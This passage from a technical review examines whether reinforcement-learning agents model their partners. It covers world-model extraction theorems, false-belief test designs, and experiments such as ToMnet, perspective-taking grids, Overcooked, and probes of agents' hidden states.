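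The result depends on goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from an agent that is perfect at immediate goals, those it must achieve right after its first action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. If the lid opens equally often for either hand, either hand is optimal, whether the lid opens 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Many decisions about partners require only this kind of comparison. An agent can choose between waiting and fetching if it knows which is better, without estimating how likely the partner is to go to box A. The conclusion is weaker, too, when the range of goals is narrow. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives a variant of the theorem in which competence at a limited set of intended outcomes implies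 only a partial world model.

The claim that an agent "contains" a model is also weaker than it sounds. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but say explicitly that they make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows. In the example with the lid, the observer, rather than the agent, combines the choices into a probability. The method also recovers the true probabilities rather than the agent's opinion of them. To recover the agent's opinion, one has to assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes, but this assumes that the model exists instead of proving it.

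### Random policies and hidden states

Learned agents often sample their actions from a probability distribution, and they rarely observe the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

With a random policy, the observer looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent starts to favour "at most $k$". This works only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two options already achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices carry no information. The error bound is also looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.1 for 25 tries at a probability of 0.5 with no failures. It still shrinks towards zero as the number of tries grows.

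The extension to partial observation covers even an environment in which every state looks the same, so the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Only the first step requires knowledge of the environment, because after that the agent can do no better than wander at random until the required events have happened. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent in this environment would need no model.

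Wandering is optimal only because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes warns that the result may fail if delay is penalised. Delay is penalised in the two-box scene, so the extension may not hold there.

### The partner as part of the environment

These theorems describe a single agent in an environment. To apply them to a partner, one has to treat the partner as part of that environment. If the partner follows a fixed rule $\pi_2$ that depends only on the visible state, the agent faces the transition probabilities

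$$P(s' \mid s, a^1) = \sum_{a^2} \pi_2(a^2 \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^1, a^2),$$

which average over what the partner might do. The partner's habits are now part of the dynamics, and an agent with broad competence alongside this partner must have a policy that encodes their effects. As Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out, this treatment is correct when the other agents are frozen and fails when they are all learning at once. Other kinds of partner break other assumptions of the extraction theorem.

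| The partner | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| reacts to the visible state by a fixed rule | none |
| follows a fixed rule that also depends on its private memory | the agent sees the whole state |
| has a hidden type that never changes | the agent sees the whole state; every state is reachable from every other |
| learns alongside the agent | transition probabilities never change |

The behaviour of any partner with a false belief depends on private memory. Adding the partner's history $\tau^2$ to the state makes the transition probabilities constant again, but the agent can't see that history. Working out where the key probably is isn't enough either, because the partner may act on a different belief about its location.

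Hidden types cause a further problem because the agent can't change them. The cooks in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen, for example, differed in speed, and nothing the agent did could make a slow cook fast. Partners that learn are harder still. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes two obstacles to inferring a partner's policy from past interaction. The partner's policy changes while the agent collects evidence, so the evidence doesn't come from a single policy. The partner may also be modelling the agent, which starts a regress of guesses about guesses.

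*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a theorem better suited to hidden types. It allows hidden states and random policies, and requires good performance only on average. The theorem concerns what an agent's memory must distinguish when the agent bets on what it will observe if it takes certain actions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the partner watched the key move in one and was away in the other. The agent bets on whether the partner will bring the key within ten steps if the agent waits at the door. The chance is 90 per cent after the first history and 10 per cent after the second.

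If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it has to bet the same way after both, and it wins half the time on average. An agent that told the histories apart would win 90 per cent of the time, so the first agent loses $1 - 0.5/0.9 \approx 44$ per cent of the success available to it. This is exactly the minimum loss that Nayebi's theorem gives for this case. An agent that loses less must have a memory that separates the histories at least some of the time. A corollary applies the argument to hidden "regimes", background conditions that change which bet is best. A partner's type fits this description, and the corollary is the closest of the results to a theorem about partners, although Nayebi doesn't discuss partners.

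With simple bets, the agent bets the same way on a partner that brings the key 60 per cent of the time as on one that brings it 90 per cent of the time. Nayebi proves that in some environments no set of such bets can recover the underlying probabilities. They can be recovered approximately with graded bets, in which the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the agent switches shows how likely it takes the event to be. With five evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.1.

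So far, this covers only which histories an agent's memory must keep apart, whereas part (c) of the standard requires it to treat some histories as the same. For example, the agent should end up in the same memory state whether its partner was out of the room or facing the wall. Nayebi has a result that would establish this, but it assumes a minimal memory, which separates histories only when the difference changes a confident bet. An agent can do just as well without a minimal memory, by learning a separate response to each cue.

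An agent with a minimal memory might also fail to distinguish a partner that wrongly expects the key in box A from one that wants a lamp from box A, unless one of the bets depended on the difference. If nobody tests the agent with a partner facing the wall, we can't infer from its performance how it would handle one. Nayebi makes the general point that no such theorem can prove that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

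Even an observer who could recover every transition probability would have only a table of numbers. One entry might be a 95 per cent chance that the partner goes to box A, given that it was outside when the key moved. An agent that tracks beliefs and one that tracks lines of gaze can both have policies that yield this entry. The observer could label some rows "partner believes A", but that would be the observer's interpretation. Richens and colleagues add that transition probabilities generally don't settle which of two variables affects the other when both change at the same time. For example, a partner's head and feet may turn together because its gaze guides its steps or because its steps carry its gaze along, and the table would be the same in either case. They cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in the environment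 itself must have learned causal relations. Adapting to changed conditions is therefore evidence of more knowledge than achieving new goals under the old conditions.

### One policy, different mechanisms

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, question whether a partner model should matter. They point out that model-based agents, which predict the consequences of actions before choosing, and model-free agents, which learn directly which actions earn reward, can express the same behaviour. They conclude that theory of mind, if it is a capability, should be defined by the problem it solves, whether or not the agent has an explicit model. An agent can even predict its partner perfectly without describing the partner's mental state, by relying on a variable perfectly correlated with what the partner is actually considering.

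This seems to contradict Richens and colleagues' claim that there is no model-free path to general agents, but the conflict mostly disappears when "contain" is used in its technical sense. If a model-free agent and a model-based agent have the same policy, they give the same answers to the observer's either-or questions, so the observer recovers the same world model from both. The observer therefore can't use the extraction method to determine which kind of agent gave the answers.

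Suppose one agent works out what its partner believes and chooses the best response, and a second agent looks up each action in a list of what the first would do after every possible history. The two agents have the same $\pi(a \mid \tau)$ for every history $\tau$. A behavioural experiment only supplies histories and records actions, so no such experiment can tell them apart.

With ten possible observations per step, the list would have to cover $10^{20}$ histories of 20 steps, far more than the agent's network could store one by one. Knowing the network's size can therefore rule out a plain list, but not a compact alternative such as the line-of-gaze rule, which may take no more memory than tracking beliefs.

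The mechanism can also change within one agent. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) argues that people don't always need theory of mind to cooperate and don't use it by default. Two people may have to think about each other to work out a joint strategy, then carry on without doing so once they are familiar with each other. If artificial agents do something similar, proof that an agent modelled its partner early in training wouldn't show that it still does.

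Riemer and colleagues hold that whether an agent has a model makes no practical difference once it predicts well. That is reasonable for two agents that would act alike after every history they will ever meet. But an observer sees only a finite sample of histories, and two agents that agree on all of it may act differently in the next case, as the absence rule and belief tracking do when the partner stays in the room and faces the wall. The mechanism also matters to anyone who can alter the agent's internal state. If an agent has a single state for "partner believes A", overwriting that state should change every decision that depends on the belief. In the agent with the list, changing an entry affects only what the agent does after one history.

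## Experiments that vary what the partner can see or know

An experimenter can test whether an agent takes account of its partner's view by running the same scene twice and changing only what the partner has seen. If the agent acts differently the second time, its decision must depend on something connected with the partner's view, but a single pair of trials rarely shows what.

### Conditions for the two-box scene

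In the two-box scene, the obvious pair of trials has the partner either watch the key move from box A to box B or stay away while it happens. Suppose both boxes have lids, so that looking at a box doesn't reveal the key, and the partner comes back in beside box B as before. An agent that tracks beliefs waits at the door for a partner that watched, and fetches the key for one that didn't. Three simpler kinds of agent could be mistaken for it:

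- A gaze follower expects the partner to go to whichever box it faces as it comes in.
- An agent that assumes shared knowledge expects the partner to know whatever the agent knows, and so to go straight to the key.
- An agent with a missed-event rule fetches the key for any partner that missed something that happened to it.

| What the partner has seen | Faces on return | Key is in | Belief tracking | Gaze following | Shared knowledge | Missed-event rule |
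|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key's move to B | B | B | wait | wait | wait | wait |
| the key in A, but not its move to B | A | B | fetch | fetch | wait (wrong) | fetch |
| the key's move to B | A | B | wait | fetch (wrong) | wait | wait |
| the key in A, but not its move to B | B | B | fetch | wait (wrong) | wait (wrong) | fetch |
| nothing; it knows only that one box holds the key | B | B | wait | wait | wait | fetch (wrong) |
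| the key in A, but not its move to B and back | A | A | wait | wait | wait | fetch (wrong) |

Comparing the first two rows, the obvious pair, exposes only the agent that assumes shared knowledge. To expose the gaze follower, the experimenter must turn the partner towards the box where it doesn't expect the key. The last two rows separate a false belief from ignorance and from a missed event that made no difference. A partner that has never seen the key will presumably try box B first, because it enters right beside that box, so it needs no help, whereas a partner that wrongly believes the key is in box A will walk past box B.

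An agent that assumes its partner knows everything it knows would wait in all six rows, as would an agent that never fetches anything. Adding a trial in which an informed partner enters at the far end of the room would distinguish the two. In that trial the agent could reach the key first, so it should fetch the key whatever the partner believes.

An agent using the line-of-gaze rule would still pass every row, and only a transfer test like Heyes's challenges that rule. The table is also useful only if the agent hasn't trained on all of it, so the experimenter should train the agent on some rows and test it on the others with learning switched off.

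### Food that a dominant can see

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Aqeel Labash and colleagues built a simplified version of Hare and colleagues' food competition. A subordinate controlled by a neural network starts at the left edge of a small grid, facing right. A dominant and one piece of food appear at random within a five-by-five area, which gives more than 20,000 possible starting arrangements. Each animal sees the half of the grid in front of it. The dominant follows a fixed script.

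The subordinate receives a reward of 1,000 if it reaches food that the dominant can't see, and −1,000 if the dominant can see it. Each time step subtracts 0.1, and the episode ends after 100 steps if neither agent has eaten, so staying away from the food loses at most 10 points. To choose well, the subordinate has to combine the dominant's position, the direction it faces and the position of the food, and then remember the result while it walks, because it may lose sight of the dominant and the food.

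Labash and colleagues tested which way of presenting the world makes this easiest to learn. With egocentric vision, the network receives positions relative to the subordinate, so the whole scene rotates when the subordinate turns. With allocentric vision, the network receives a fixed map. Actions were also either egocentric (forward, back, left and right) or allocentric (north, south, east and west). The researchers trained agents with all four pairings of vision and action for 20 million steps each, then tested them on every possible starting arrangement.

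Only the agent with egocentric vision and egocentric actions learned the task well. It took the food in 93.38 per cent of the cases where the dominant couldn't see it, and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of the cases where the dominant could. With a map and compass-point actions, the figures were 78.49 and 95.89 per cent, and the agent with a map and egocentric actions did about as well as that. The agent with egocentric vision and compass-point actions took only 32.59 per cent of the food it should have taken. (The preprint gives this last figure to the agent with a map and compass-point actions, for which it also reports 78.49 per cent. The published version corrects the slip.)

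These figures depend on navigation as well as judgement. An agent that gets lost also avoids the food, so a high avoidance score is weak evidence of good judgement unless the agent reliably eats when it should. The weakest agent was handicapped because its input didn't include its own heading, so it could see food straight ahead without knowing whether that direction was north.

Another experiment tested the network's ability to judge what the dominant could see separately from its ability to act on that judgement. The researchers took the same network without its memory layer and trained it on labelled examples to report whether the dominant could see the food. With a map, it passed 90 per cent accuracy after four rounds of training. With egocentric vision, it reached only about 83 per cent after twenty. The map made the judgement easier but made it harder to learn to act on it.

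Labash and colleagues also trained a linear decoder, a simple kind of probe, on each layer of the four reward-trained networks. In three of the four types of agent, it could reliably read out whether the dominant saw the food. Accuracy peaked around the last convolutional layer, which processes the visual input, and the memory layer, then fell slightly towards the output. Only one type of agent did well, so at least two of the weaker types also contained the information but apparently had trouble turning it into the right moves. Nobody altered the information inside the successful agent to see whether its choices would change accordingly, so the decoder results leave part (b) of the standard for belief tracking open.

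### Rewards that contain the answer

The successful agent changed its behaviour according to what the dominant could see, but its reward had trained it to do that. Whenever it reached the food, the sign of the reward indicated whether the dominant could see the food. The labelled examples in the separate experiment supplied the same information.

The rule the agent had to learn was also simple. The grid had no obstacles, so the dominant could see any food on the side it was facing. The agent didn't have to predict anything the dominant would do, because the environment applied the penalty automatically. Replacing the dominant with a lamp that lit half the grid, and penalising the agent for eating lit food, would have left the task unchanged.

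Labash and colleagues largely accept this. They write that their agents "used more simple cues" and had no reason to work out anything about the dominant's view except whether it contained food. Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which concerns whether another individual knows about an object, from level 2, which concerns how the object looks to that individual. Unlike children and chimpanzees, these agents had trained on the test itself, so the researchers call the agents' achievement "level 0", meaning level 1 behaviour that appears only after extensive training.

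*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* uses the mirror test to illustrate the general problem. In this test, an animal that touches a mark on its own forehead is taken to recognise its reflection. An engineer who knew about the test could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detected a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is invalid for people.

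A programmer wrote the rule that the robot in this 2025 paper follows, while a trained agent learns its rule from its reward, but in both cases somebody has fitted the behaviour to the test.

The coin-thief task in *SocialAI* (2021), a set of social tasks for reward-trained agents, has the same weakness. A thief stops the agent in a room containing six coins and demands all of them. The agent earns a reward only if it hands over exactly as many coins as the thief can see. The thief looks first at the agent and then to one side, each time seeing a five-by-five square, which is smaller than the agent's own view. According to *SocialAI*, the task requires theory of mind because the thief has a false belief about how many coins there are. But an agent can earn the reward by remembering the two directions and counting the coins in the two squares, and it can learn from the reward whether it counted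 correctly.

More varied training doesn't remove the difficulty. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tasks based on the same food competition. A small network with a memory and no built-in theory of mind reached high accuracy when its training covered the full variety of tasks, but had trouble generalising when its training covered less. That would be expected if the network had learned responses to the conditions it met rather than a common state behind them, though networks can also generalise badly for other reasons. In *Leveraging First Person Experience*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda start with a rule-based program that solves a similar game and replace its parts with neural networks one at a time to find the source of the trouble. They are particularly interested in how an agent could learn to infer what others believe from what they perceive.

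### An observer that predicts misinformed agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet only to predict what other agents would do, and the training didn't reward any particular response to a false belief. One part of the network summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes, which reveals things like its favourite object. A second part summarises the current episode so far, and a third combines both summaries with the current scene to predict the agent's next action.

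In the false-belief experiments, the observed agents moved through a maze and saw only a five-by-five window around themselves. Each had to reach a subgoal and then its preferred one of four objects. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four objects instantly swapped places with probability 0.1. The agent could see the swap if the objects were in its window; otherwise it carried on as though nothing had moved. ToMnet trained on 40 of these agents and then had to predict the behaviour of 40 others.

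The researchers turned these swaps into a Sally–Anne test. They forced an agent to walk past its preferred object to the subgoal, and varied the length of the walk so that a swap would happen either inside or outside its window. They then measured how much the swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{back} \mid \text{no swap}) - \pi(\text{back} \mid \text{swap})}{\pi(\text{back} \mid \text{no swap})}.$$

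An agent that would turn back 80 per cent of the time without a swap and 20 per cent of the time with one shows a reduction of 75 per cent. The real agents were much less likely to turn back when the swap was in view, but a swap out of view made no difference. ToMnet predicted this pattern, although it could see the whole maze. In ordinary episodes, its predictions followed the same pattern less sharply, because it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agents' next moves.

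An observer that assumed the agents knew everything it knew would have expected them to react to every swap, so the result rules out that ToMnet was making this assumption. The pattern was much the same even when ToMnet had never seen a swap in training, so it can't have memorised how agents respond to swaps. This makes the result stronger evidence than success on a task it had trained on.

A rule about distance would also fit the results. In these mazes, an agent misses a swap when the objects are more than two squares away. ToMnet might have learned only that nearby objects affect an agent's next move more than distant ones, which would also explain the soft boundary. The rule would need a separate distance for each agent, since Rabinowitz and colleagues found that ToMnet could infer from an agent's past behaviour whether its window was small or large. A better test would compare two agents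 at the same distance from the objects, where only one agent had already seen the new arrangement.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' movements. It correctly predicted that agents with smaller windows would report more false beliefs. However, the reports didn't influence the agents' actions, because reports and actions were separate outputs of the same hidden state. Training ToMnet this way also requires every agent's reported beliefs, which Rabinowitz and colleagues don't expect to have outside a simulation.

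ToMnet predicts false beliefs but never has to act on those predictions. It has literal theory of mind at most, and part (b) of the standard, which concerns the agent's own actions, doesn't apply to it. The researchers named placing ToMnet inside an acting agent as an important next step. Later work has often kept the observer's role. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025), for example, converts Sally–Anne stories into graphs so that the experimenter can control every character, object, container, entrance and exit. Its network still sees everything that happens and only answers questions about it.

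### Agents that must work out who knows what

In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) placed three or four agents on a grid that every agent can see in full. Each agent starts with some pieces of information. On each turn, an agent can move one square and say one piece that it knows, which only agents in neighbouring squares hear. All agents earn reward by exchanging information that is new to the listener. Once an agent has the full set, it can visit its own "recharge base", where it collects a bonus, forgets what others have told it and starts again.

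If an agent sees two others meet out of earshot, it knows they may have exchanged information but has to guess what. It also has to remember what it has already told everyone, or it will waste turns repeating itself.

Sclar and colleagues compared agents with no memory, agents with an ordinary recurrent memory, and three designs with a built-in table of who knows what. All three update the table from what the agent says and hears, but they treat conversations the agent can't hear differently. One assumes the speakers shared nothing, one assumes each speaker shared the most useful piece of information, and one learns to estimate the probabilities of what was said. The best of the three earned on average 42 per cent more than the ordinary recurrent agent.

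The best possible score is unknown, so the researchers used two reference points. An "oracle" agent learned in the same way as the others but received a correct table of what everybody knew. A hand-written routine sent all agents to the middle of the grid to recite their information in turn. These are the average rewards per agent in four of the twelve settings:

| Setting | Best trained agent without the correct table | Oracle | Hand-written routine |
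|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, grid 6 squares wide, 3 pieces | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| 3 agents, grid 12 squares wide, 6 pieces | 61 | 40 | 58 |
| 4 agents, grid 6 squares wide, 8 pieces | 31 | 47 | 74 |
| 4 agents, grid 12 squares wide, 12 pieces | 16 | 33 | 99 |

In the simplest setting, trained agents nearly matched the oracle, and in one setting they beat both reference points. In the hardest, they earned less than a sixth of what the routine did, a shortfall of 83 points. The oracle had a correct table of everyone's knowledge and still earned only 33, which was 66 points less than the routine. Most of the agents' shortfall therefore has some cause other than poor modelling of others. They probably never learned to move and communicate well on a large, crowded grid.

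The same caution applies to a set of controlled tests in which the researchers scripted every agent but one. In one test, the unscripted agent should turn right only if it assumes that two agents out of earshot have exchanged information sensibly. The best design chose correctly in 25 per cent of trials on the small grid, and no design succeeded on the large grid. But the oracle scored zero on both grids, even though it didn't have to infer what anyone knew. We can therefore infer little from these failures about whether the agents could model their partners.

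Success was also hard to interpret. In a test meant to require second-order theory of mind, the free agent should head for the place where another agent is about to look for a third. The oracle passed 76 per cent of the time, and an agent with no memory, which couldn't have tracked anyone's knowledge over several turns, passed 74 per cent. Sclar and colleagues suspect that the free agent was responding to the other agent's visible movement. Without these two agents for comparison, passing the test would have looked like good evidence of second-order theory of mind.

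The environment also has no direct counterpart to the misinformed partner in the two-box scene, because agents can lack a piece of information but never hold a wrong version of it. Even a perfect score would be evidence only that an agent tracks what its partner knows, and the missed-event rule shows that an agent can do that without representing false beliefs.

### False beliefs in agents that act for reward

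The literature seems to lack a false-belief test of an agent that learned from reward, acts in the scene itself and never met the test conditions in training. Some recent work comes close in some respects. *ToM2Vec* reports that its method helps language-model agents on tests modelled on the Sally–Anne task, but the agents' training doesn't reward success at the task. *BeliefNest* (2025) presents a simulator, connected to the game Minecraft, for agents that act on nested beliefs, and demonstrates it on false-belief tasks. The simulator represents those beliefs explicitly, so an agent that uses them doesn't have to learn to track them.

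The closest candidate among reward-trained agents comes from a cooperative card game. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) had agents sort nine face-down cards into groups of the same colour. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. A hint can show several colours and may be wrong. Each player sees which cards its partner looks at, but not their colours. Instead of taking a turn, a player can end the game. Ending earlier earns more, but the players lose if the cards aren't sorted. To end early, a player has to infer the colours of cards it hasn't seen from what its partner did with them.

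In the main two-player comparison, the best average return was 7.5 when agents played with the partners they had trained with, and 4.8 when they played with agents from separate training runs. Playing safely to the end earns 4. Agents trained by the standard method ended early and won in 89 per cent of games with familiar partners, but in only 18 per cent with unfamiliar ones. When they ended early with an unfamiliar partner, they won half the time. Five people averaged 5.7 over a total of 25 games. They had to remember the cards, whereas the agents in this comparison could still see the colours of cards they had already looked at.

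The drop suggests that the agents had learned to read one partner's habits rather than to infer what any partner knew, but it isn't conclusive, because an unfamiliar partner differs in far more than what it has seen. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained probes to read card colours from the agents' hidden states, and found that accuracy fell with unfamiliar partners. However, these probes measure what an agent believes about the cards, not what it thinks its partner believes.

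The game could provide the missing test. Suppose the agent knows that a card is green, but a misleading hint marks it as blue. In one episode, the partner looked at that card before the hint appeared. In the other, the partner looked at a different card, and everything else is the same. The agent should expect its partner to start grouping blue cards around the green one, and act to prevent this, only in the second episode. If the agent had never met this kind of misleading hint in training, its reward could not have taught it how to respond.

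## Experiments that change the partner, and what the agent's memory then contains

Ruhdorfer and colleagues replaced the partner altogether in their card game. This test is cruder than changing only what the partner has seen, but easier to run. The experimenter trains the agent with one set of partners, then switches learning off and pairs the agent with a partner it has never met. The agent should adjust during the episode if it works out what its current partner is like, but carry on as before and fail if it has memorised its training partners' habits.

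Suppose an agent in the two-box scene has trained only with a partner that always waits at the door, so the agent always fetches the key. A new partner then walks to the key instead. An agent that models its partner should now stay at the door, while an agent that has memorised its role will follow the partner to the box. Researchers can also examine the agent's network while it plays with each partner, and several groups have combined this with changing the partner.

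### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) used a game in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent sees the positions of the landmarks and of the other agents, but not where the others are heading. Its network has two hidden layers and no memory, so it has to judge the others' goals from a single observation.

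After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and trained probes to predict, from one agent's internal activity, which landmark another agent would end up covering. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Probes on the raw observations did much worse, so the network had turned the positions into a form that a simple classifier could use more easily. Accuracy was lower in the second hidden layer, which is closer to the agent's actions.

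An extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports probe accuracies of 55 to 80 per cent. It suggests that accuracy never reached 100 per cent because an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will stay free, and can ignore which of the other agents goes where. The probes beat chance even at the first time step, possibly because agents tend to go to the nearest landmark.

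Matiisen and colleagues then replaced two of the three agents with scripted ones that always went straight to fixed landmarks, so the remaining agent only had to cover the free one. In one training run, an agent succeeded in 78 per cent of episodes when the free landmark was its favourite, but in only 5 and 2 per cent when it was one of the other two. When this agent played with its two usual partners, the team had covered all three landmarks in 48 per cent of episodes, and the agent had gone to its favourite in 99 per cent of those successes. The agents had divided up the landmarks by habit, so they hardly needed to read one another's intentions.

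It is tempting to conclude that the agents knew where their partners were going and failed to use the information. However, the two results come from different agents. The ordinary agents had such strong favourites that a probe could predict their goals by giving the same answer every time. For the main decoding results, the researchers therefore used agents trained with a shuffled order, so that no agent could rely on a particular partner always appearing in the same place in its input. These agents did not collapse. The journal version gives the average share of episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks:

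| Training scheme | With familiar partners | With two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 31% |
| Several versions of each agent | 61% | 30% |
| One network shared by all three agents | 33% | 38% |
| Order of agents shuffled | 43% | 40% |

The shuffled agents did almost as well with fixed partners as with familiar ones, and their partners' goals could be decoded from their activity. The experiment therefore doesn't show an agent holding information about a partner's goal and failing to act on it. The probes were unusually accurate on the ordinary agents, which adapted badly, so an agent from which information can be decoded doesn't necessarily adapt well. A partner that never varies is easy to predict from anything, even a network that contains no information about that partner.

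### Failing and succeeding for other reasons

An agent can fail with a new partner even when it doesn't need to model partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Whichever button Alice presses, the animal can be identified by whether the number is odd or even. Bob doesn't need to know anything about Alice, but agents that had trained in pairs still failed when the researchers mixed the pairs, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that its own Alice tended to light. A Bob that had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

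Gessler and colleagues then looked for the same problem in Overcooked. They trained ten agents in self-play and paired each with the others. They also trained ten agents that started their episodes in situations collected from games between different agents. This second group still played only with copies of themselves, so they had no opportunity to learn another partner's habits. These are the average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary agents did badly with strangers:

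| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with a copy | Ordinary training: with a stranger | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

The varied starts nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit. Many of the failures had therefore come from unfamiliar situations, such as a plate on an unusual counter. In Coordination Ring a gap of 71 points remained, so unfamiliar situations explain only part of the problem there. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination with strangers. They built a version with hidden information, in which experience of many situations is not enough.

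Success with unfamiliar partners is just as ambiguous. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents only with copies of themselves, but changed the environment in every episode. In their simplest game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn reward by standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, a pair can learn a routine in which one agent goes up and the other goes down, and each can then fail with a partner that learned the opposite routine. Agents trained with changing positions scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, where an agent that responded perfectly would have scored 0.955.

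Jha and colleagues attribute this to general norms of cooperation. One such norm might be to leave a square to whoever is closer to it. An agent that follows this norm has to see where its partner is, but it needs no information about how this partner differs from others. It could pass a replacement test without modelling its partner's ability, goal or belief.

Norms of this kind don't always emerge. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a foraging game in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, they achieved about half as much as agents that had also trained with a variety of partners. Varying the environment had evidently not prevented Jha and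 colleagues' agents from settling on private conventions.

A replacement test is easier to interpret if the new partner differs in one known trait and otherwise behaves in familiar ways. Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen experiment comes close to this.

### A cook that assigns its partner's work

Mon-Williams and colleagues divided the work in Overcooked into preparing ingredients and serving soup. They trained one network for each task and built every partner from the same two networks. Partners differed only in how long they waited between actions, so only the pace of an unfamiliar partner was new to the agent.

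During training, the wait for each task was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps. In the tests it was 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe the test partners as new to the agent. Most of the test combinations of waits could not have occurred in training, and waits of 0 and 10 steps are outside the training range. A few combinations could have occurred, because both lists include 2 and 3.

The agent had one unusual power. Besides moving and handling food, it could set which task its partner worked on. A partner that is quick at serving and slow with ingredients should serve, so an agent that can detect the difference will deliver more soup. The researchers compared this agent with three others:

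- an agent without memory
- an agent with memory that had trained with only one partner
- an agent with memory that had trained with the full range of partners, but couldn't choose their tasks

The results for each kitchen and type of agent come from the highest-scoring agent of five training runs.

Across the five kitchens, the full agent delivered more soup than the agent without memory and the agent that had trained with one partner. It also matched partners to tasks better, in that a partner spent more time on a task the more its speeds favoured that task. This is stronger evidence of partner modelling than the amount of soup, which would also rise if the agent had become a better cook. An agent that assigns tasks according to its partner's speeds must have some information about those speeds, by the same argument as for success rates in the two-box scene.

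In a second experiment, the partner's speeds changed during the episode. The researchers trained a separate agent on episodes of 600 steps, half of which included a change at a random time in the middle part. In the tests, a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving became slow with ingredients and fast at serving at step 300. In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The agent's hidden states also came to resemble those from episodes in which the partner had been the faster server throughout.

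The changes in training came at random times, so the agent couldn't have been following a schedule. It might still have followed a simple rule, such as giving the partner the other task whenever the current one goes slowly. This rule requires a memory of recent progress, but no lasting record of how fast the partner is at each task. Testing the agent with a partner that is slow at both tasks, but slower at one, would help to show whether it keeps such a record. An agent following the rule would keep switching the partner between tasks, whereas one that remembered both speeds would settle on the task the partner does faster.

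Whether the agent adapted to its partners depended on its own pace. It normally waited two steps between actions. When the researchers made it faster, it learned to ignore its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. When they made it slower, it struggled to learn an effective policy. This supports the claim in the title of Mon-Williams and colleagues' paper that partner modelling emerges only when it matters. It also means the finding of partner modelling depends on a setting chosen to encourage it.

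### What the probes measured

To find out what the agents remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded hidden states from episodes with 46 different partners and trained linear probes to read each partner's speed at each task. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the episode went on. Accuracy was highest for the full agent, lower for the agent that had trained with one partner, and lowest for the agent that couldn't choose its partner's task.

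This last agent trained with the full range of partners, but its memory revealed less about their speeds than that of an agent trained with only one. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that varied partners aren't enough, and that an agent won't store much information about its partner unless it has some way to use it.

However, control also gives the agent its own decisions to remember. If the full agent has assigned its partner to serving, its hidden state probably retains a trace of that decision. The decision depends on the partner's speeds, so a probe could infer the speeds partly from the decision. The agent would still have needed the speed information to decide, but the probe's higher accuracy might not reflect a more detailed record of the partner.

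The agent trained with one partner gives the best evidence here that an agent's memory can contain decodable information about a partner without the agent adapting to that partner. Its training did not require it to tell partners apart, and it did worse with new ones. Their speeds could still be decoded from its memory with better accuracy than the baseline. A recurrent network retains traces of recent events, such as how long the pot has been empty, and these depend on how fast the partner works.

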